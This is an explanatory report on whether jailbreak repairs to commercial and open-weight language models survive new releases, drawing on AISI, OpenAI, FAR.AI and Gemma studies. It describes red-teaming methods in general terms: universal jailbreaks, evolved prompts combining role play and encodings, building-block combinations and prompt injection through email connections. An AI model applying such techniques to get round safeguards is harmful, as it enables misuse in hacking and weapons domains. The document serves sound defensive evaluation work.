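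The new classifier probably catches some rewordings, because Anthropic trained it to recognise a behaviour, not just a particular prompt. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is encouraging, but it can't settle the second or third question without figures for how many attacks were tried and how many worked. The verdict also covered the old safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had already got past.

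### Turning findings into regression tests

To turn a finding into a regression test, a developer saves the attack with everything needed to repeat it, such as the operator's instructions and any documents the model could read. The developer also decides what counts as a pass and who or what will judge the answers. The test then runs on every new version.

The number of times to rerun an attack after a repair depends on how often it originally worked. If it worked one time in five, an unrepaired system would pass a single run 80% of the time but 20 runs in a row only about 1% of the time. For an attack that worked one time in 20, the rule of thumb for failed attempts gives about 60 runs.

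Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that behaviour can change when someone edits the instructions sent to the model or updates the documents it searches, even though the surrounding product's code may look the same. These changes are reasons to repeat the tests, as is a new version of the model. Drawing on experience with an assistant for clinical research software, Zhou also recommends a fixed set of ordinary questions to check factual accuracy. Running these after a repair can show whether the system has started refusing legitimate work.

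The test also has to record which model answered. If Fable 5 passes a saved attack to Opus 4.8, a harmless reply shows that the classifier worked, but it doesn't show how Fable 5 would have responded. A later change to the classifier could expose a weakness in Fable 5 that the test never reached.

Passing every regression test shows only that the old attacks no longer work. The regular expressions in the rapid response experiment would have done well on a test of the original techniques, but they did much worse on the variants. Public benchmarks have the same problem. Ming and colleagues say they are largely static, so a classifier can score well on them and still miss a threat that appeared later.

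A developer can improve the tests by generating fresh variants for each release and keeping them out of the training data. Proliferation, the method that produces training examples for rapid response, could also produce these variants. But they would all be based on techniques that someone had already reported. To find a new technique, a person or program still has to attack the repaired system without being limited to known techniques.

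## Whether the repairs last

A repair can later fail if an attacker finds a way around it or a new model replaces the repaired one. To find out whether a repair lasts, testers have to attack successive versions of the model and compare the results, which few have done publicly.

### A forty-fold increase in effort

AISI tested more than 30 leading models in the two years after November 2023. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in ten minutes on the earlier system, but needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on the later one. They still broke every system they tested, including these two.

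The comparison shows that much stronger safeguards were possible by 2025. It is weaker evidence that safeguards in general were improving, because AISI presents the pair as an example and doesn't say that one company developed both systems. Davies found that companies differ a great deal even at the same moment. The time would have risen steeply without either company improving if the earlier system came from a company that spent little on safeguards and the later one from a company that spent a lot.

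The first jailbreak took only ten minutes partly because AISI's expert used a publicly known technique, whereas the later system required a new one. Blocking the known technique might have raised the earlier system's time from minutes to hours, so part of the increase could reflect the repair of a single known weakness. AISI credits extra safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of universal jailbreaks, but two timings aren't enough to tell how much each contributed. Luck may also have played a part, since an expert who tries the right idea first can finish much sooner.

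The figures also apply only to biological misuse, and AISI reports much more limited progress on other subjects.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

AISI's tests of OpenAI's models allow a closer comparison, because they cover successive models from one company. These tests concerned hacking.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with what it called its strongest set of safeguards to date. According to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model acted as an agent over many messages. OpenAI made a repair, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from confirming that it blocked the jailbreak.

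For the next model, AISI and OpenAI repeated the cycle several times, with AISI reporting jailbreaks, OpenAI improving the system, and AISI attacking again. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its published account of the model's safety tests, says AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some let the model work through long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, with little apparent loss of ability.

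This is some of the clearest public evidence of what happens when skilled attackers adapt to repairs, and the attackers succeeded every time. But AISI had information that an ordinary attacker would have to guess. It could read the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations, see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and learn immediately how the classifiers had labelled each message.

The system card describes the rounds together, without separate times or counts, so readers can't tell how much the repairs helped. If the first jailbreak took AISI two hours and the last took twenty, the repairs helped considerably, even though AISI succeeded both times. If every round took two hours, OpenAI was removing individual jailbreaks without making the next one harder to find.

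By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. Four private organisations had also attacked the system for more than a month. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch, but it makes a weaker claim about AISI's.

OpenAI gives more detail about a jailbreak that it found itself. It searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on an A100, a chip widely used for AI. It then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks that can require hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, almost exactly as many as without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it completed 10.0% in OpenAI's initial tests and none after further repairs.

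The fall from 10% to zero is good evidence that OpenAI fixed that attack, but the rounds with AISI show that it is little evidence of whether the next attack will work.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from the safeguards around the model. When OpenAI tested the models without these safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted multi-turn jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5. But its safeguards against hacking blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that these safeguards can disrupt harmless users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

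The new safeguards included classifiers that detect warning signs in the model's internal activity while it writes. Those signs differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune the classifiers for each one. A repair to a classifier doesn't automatically carry over to the next release. Someone has to repeat it, or at least check that the new classifier doesn't have the same flaw.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

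OpenAI ran that kind of check before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI repeated earlier jailbreaks on the new model and its safeguards and found no material regressions. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, none of the previously reported hacking jailbreaks produced an exploit that counted as a success. Systematic variations of known attacks also failed.

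This is the strongest sign in the public results for commercial models that repairs can survive a new release and stop close variants of the original attacks. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. It added mitigations for these and was still testing them against adapted attacks when it published the card.

Four private organisations looked for jailbreaks that would unlock forbidden behaviour in GPT-6 Astra without making it much less capable, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. That is encouraging, but the card's section on jailbreak testing doesn't include rounds with AISI like those for GPT-5.6, which AISI broke in every round. Readers therefore can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra would have withstood the same team.

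OpenAI's biology tests cover more releases. They measure how the model answers on its own, without the surrounding classifiers. Converted into failure rates, the scores in the two system cards are:

| Model | Unsafe answers to the most serious requests | Harmless requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 3.9% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 4.2% | 8.3% |
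| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.2% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4 gave far fewer unsafe answers than GPT-5.2 but refused twice as many harmless requests. The next two models refused far fewer harmless requests but gave slightly more unsafe answers. GPT-6 Astra then gave almost no unsafe answers, while refusing slightly more harmless requests. Over the whole series, both kinds of failure became much rarer, although several releases made one of them more common.

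SecureBio, an outside organisation that works on biological security, found a larger downside when it tested the models with safeguards. GPT-6 Astra blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2%.

Some of the progress against jailbreaks didn't last long. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the card that OpenAI published with its November models. OpenAI observed regressions in jailbreak resistance and responded by adjusting both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz describes the problem as partly mitigated.

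A refusal boundary determines which requests the model should decline. A stricter boundary can keep a jailbroken model further from the most dangerous answers, but it doesn't necessarily make the jailbreak less effective, and it can make the model refuse more requests it should answer. Tightening the boundary is therefore more like adding a safety margin than repairing the weakness that caused the regression.

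Anthropic's models may also have become less resistant to attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) gives separate results for one of the simplest attacks in the HackAgent evaluation, a single persuasive message that the attacker can't revise after a refusal. The attack worked in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the increase.

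### Old attacks on four generations of Gemma

Companies rarely publish the results of running the same attacks on several generations of a model. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) reports such a test on Google's Gemma models, which anyone can download. It covers one model from each of four generations, released between 2024 and 2026.

Mitra used a program that evolves jailbreaks. It combines harmful requests with strategies such as role play and with various encodings, then keeps changing the results. For each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm, it saves the attack that scores best. Mitra ran the program three times against each model, then tried each collection of saved attacks on the other three models. A separate language model judged the answers.

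| Model | Attacks that produced harmful content | Attacks that avoided a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7 billion parameters) | 21.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 19.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 33.7% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 12.3% | 33.9% |

The study's first version counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, so it reported the higher figures. A revised version in November 2026 counts an attack as successful only if the judge also rated the answer harmful. Gemma 3 did worst and Gemma 4 did best under both methods.

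Gemma 3 also did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run, but three runs per model are too few to establish statistical significance. The judge's ratings are another weakness. When Mitra had a larger model recheck 46 answers that the judge had rated harmful, the larger model rated only 34 of them harmful.

If the decline was real, its cause is unclear. Gemma 3 was the first generation that could read images, and Mitra suggests the redesign may have disrupted earlier safety training. Changes in the training data or method could also explain it. Gemma 4 also reads images, so image input doesn't always make a model easier to jailbreak.

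The averages hide large differences between subjects. Attacks seeking help with cybercrime succeeded 83% of the time on Gemma 3 and 2% on Gemma 4. For misinformation, the rate rose from 17% on Gemma 2 to 80% on Gemma 3, and was still 53% on Gemma 4.

Attacks that the program had evolved against one generation rarely worked on another. They produced harmful content only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time, and least often on Gemma 4. These low rates don't show that Google repaired the old weaknesses, because attacks evolved against later generations also rarely worked on Gemma 1, succeeding at most 7.9% of the time. Google can't have repaired Gemma 1 against attacks that didn't exist when it was released.

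The attacks seem to have fitted one model so closely that almost any change of model broke them. The same could happen in a regression test. An old jailbreak may fail on a new release because the developer fixed the weakness, or simply because the new model responds differently to that wording. In the second case, an attacker might get the jailbreak working again with a few adjustments.

Testing only with old attacks can also hide a new problem. Attacks from the other generations succeeded against Gemma 3 between 4.5% and 6.7% of the time, while attacks evolved against Gemma 3 itself succeeded about a third of the time.

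Techniques that people invent may carry over better than attacks that a program has tuned to one model. In the 2025 agent competition, attacks that beat a robust model often worked on weaker ones. OpenAI's regression tests are therefore somewhat more convincing than the Gemma results alone would suggest, because jailbreaks that work across many requests probably depend less on exact wording.

### Whether repairs spread between developers

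Even public jailbreaks used to last for months. In 2023, Shen and colleagues collected jailbreak prompts shared online and identified five that were especially effective against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

Developers now often block well-known prompts, but the ideas behind them can still work in a different form. Timm and colleagues tested this in July 2026 by assembling 67 building blocks, such as a fictional setting, an encoding or a follow-up message, mostly adapted from public jailbreaks. The blocks can form more than 100 million combinations. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together, looking for universal jailbreaks in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and hacking.

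| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5, meaning they were universal in at least one area. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), put the estimated cost of breaking the model for hacking alone at $24.

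FAR.AI says every weakness it found is of a known type that other developers already defend against. If so, publishing a defence isn't enough to get other companies to adopt it. Each company still has to build it, pay to run it and accept some extra refusals. An attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok instead, so a repair at one company protects the public less when a similarly capable model is easy to break.

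Results are mixed across successive models from the same company. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 either, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resisted these techniques across more than one release. For Grok, the number of expert combinations that unlocked biology fell from ten in version 4.3 to none in version 4.5. In the other four areas, version 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as version 4.3. SpaceXAI evidently improved its protection against biological misuse without fixing the same kinds of weakness in other areas.

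The $14,000 figure is only a lower bound on what random searches with FAR.AI's tools would probably cost, if those tools can produce a universal jailbreak at all. The researchers left out attacks that learn from the target's replies, though they acknowledge that such attacks can work particularly well against the most robust models. They also tested the models only in chat, not as agents.

AISI's results show that a model can resist every known technique in a large test and still be vulnerable to someone who invents a new one. Its experts found universal jailbreaks for hacking in both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, although FAR.AI's test found none in either model. A few hours of an expert's time would normally cost far less than $14,000. The comparison isn't exact, because AISI had inside information about GPT-5.6's safeguards and OpenAI has since worked on the jailbreaks AISI reported.

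FAR.AI therefore calls its test a minimal standard, which a model can pass without being secure. Failing it shows that a company hasn't adopted defences its competitors already use.

### Copies that a developer cannot repair

The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. Gemma 4 resisted attacks better than Gemma 3, but anyone who has downloaded Gemma 3 can keep using it, and attackers have a strong reason to do so.

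Open-weight models can also start with weaker safeguards. Oathout and colleagues tested six models in September 2026, and the leading open-weight model had the highest violation rate, at 44%. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%. The researchers asked for help with hacking in single messages, using 20 different tactics to get the models to cooperate. They counted an answer as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on.

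The comparison covers the models as released, so it may understate the difference, since people can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing. But openness doesn't explain the whole gap, and how much a developer invests in safeguards also matters. The closed models ranged from below 1% to nearly 16%, and FAR.AI broke two closed models for less than $300 each.

Open-weight models limit how long a repair to a closed model remains useful. If a company makes its best model almost impossible to misuse for hacking, but an open-weight model matches its ability a year later, attackers no longer need the company's model. AISI argues that strong safeguards are still worthwhile because they create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders can prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. On this view, a temporary repair can do a great deal of good if defenders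 use that time, for example if a software company finds and fixes its own vulnerabilities.

### Three reasons why a later model may do better

A later model may resist more attacks in testing because the developer fixed particular findings, because it strengthened safeguards generally, or because the test changed. The reason matters when predicting how well the model will resist a new attack. Fixing reported jailbreaks may not stop new ones, and changing the test does not make the model safer.

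The best evidence that particular repairs work comes from tests of a single attack. OpenAI reduced the success rate of its own best jailbreak against GPT-5.6 from 10% to zero, and Anthropic says its new classifier for Fable 5 stops the technique Amazon reported more than 99% of the time. These results show that developers can block a known technique when they concentrate on it.

General investment in safeguards better explains FAR.AI's results. OpenAI and Anthropic can't have repaired 1,500 unfamiliar combinations one by one, so their safeguards must have detected something the combinations had in common. AISI likewise concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort a company puts into developing, testing and deploying them. But the two explanations overlap, because developers use particular findings to train broad defences. A classifier trained on many reported jailbreaks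 may also detect unreported ones.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the answers are judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three open-weight models. Attacks written in less common languages had an average success rate of 96.0% when software judged the answers by matching keywords, but 2.7% when a language model judged them. A developer who switched from the first method to the second between releases could report a large improvement without having changed the model.

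In the same study, changing how many attempts each attack received, and how the researchers arranged them, reversed the ranking of two attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) couldn't always reproduce the success rates that an attack's inventors had published. So if a published attack does worse in a later test, a different set-up may be as good an explanation as a repair.

Testing a new model only on prompts that defeated an earlier one can make it look safer than its predecessor when it isn't. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on a random 10% of a large set of prompts. If a developer builds a test only from the prompts that beat the old model, the old model will score 0% and the new one about 90%, even though they are equally resistant.

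OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra has some of this problem, because the models that wrote the prompts were told to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that it expects its older models to do worse on them for that reason. In a separate comparison, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If those tests used similar prompts, the real difference between the models is probably smaller.

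The MLCommons benchmark avoids the problem by not scoring any model that helped to create or tune its attacks. OpenAI instead took half of its fixed prompts from an attacking model whose prompts it hadn't used in training, which helps show whether the training generalised. It also used unfamiliar attackers that adapted over several messages, and GPT-6 Astra again did better than earlier models. That result is more persuasive because those attackers could look for GPT-6 Astra's own weaknesses.

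A test that stays the same can also become too easy. One of OpenAI's tests used known prompt injections against the connections between a model and services such as email. GPT-5.1 scored 65% on it, and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 100%, but GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, succeeded in 3.77% of its indirect attacks on that model. OpenAI has since dropped the older test. GPT-Red's success rate fell to 0.21% against GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so an unfamiliar attacker might do better.

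A developer could separate the three explanations by keeping the old model and testing it alongside the new one. Both would face the saved attacks, and testers would spend the same effort inventing new attacks against each. The results would then point to different explanations:

| Main reason for the better score | Saved attacks on the new model | New attacks on the new model | Old model in the new test |
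|---|---|---|---|
| Particular repairs | Mostly fail | Work about as often as on the old model | Scores about as badly as before |
| General investment | Mostly fail | Work less often than on the old model | Scores about as badly as before |
| A change in the test | Work about as often as before, if the judge stays the same | Work about as often as on the old model | Also scores better |

The Gemma results suggest that the developer should also let testers reword saved attacks slightly and retry them before counting them as fixed, because attacks can fail on a new model for reasons unrelated to any repair. Ideally, the developer would also train a copy of the new model without the repair. If the saved attacks fail on that copy too, their failure on the repaired model isn't evidence that the repair worked.

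Training a second copy of a leading commercial model would be extremely expensive, but developers could train second copies of small models instead, or switch off a single classifier and repeat the test. Mitra's study comes fairly close to the rest of this design, since it used the same attacking program, judge and number of attempts for every generation. But Mitra had no access to Google's training records, so the study can't connect the changes in resistance to particular repairs. OpenAI and Anthropic have such records for their own models, along with the old versions and the reported attacks, and could publish the comparison.
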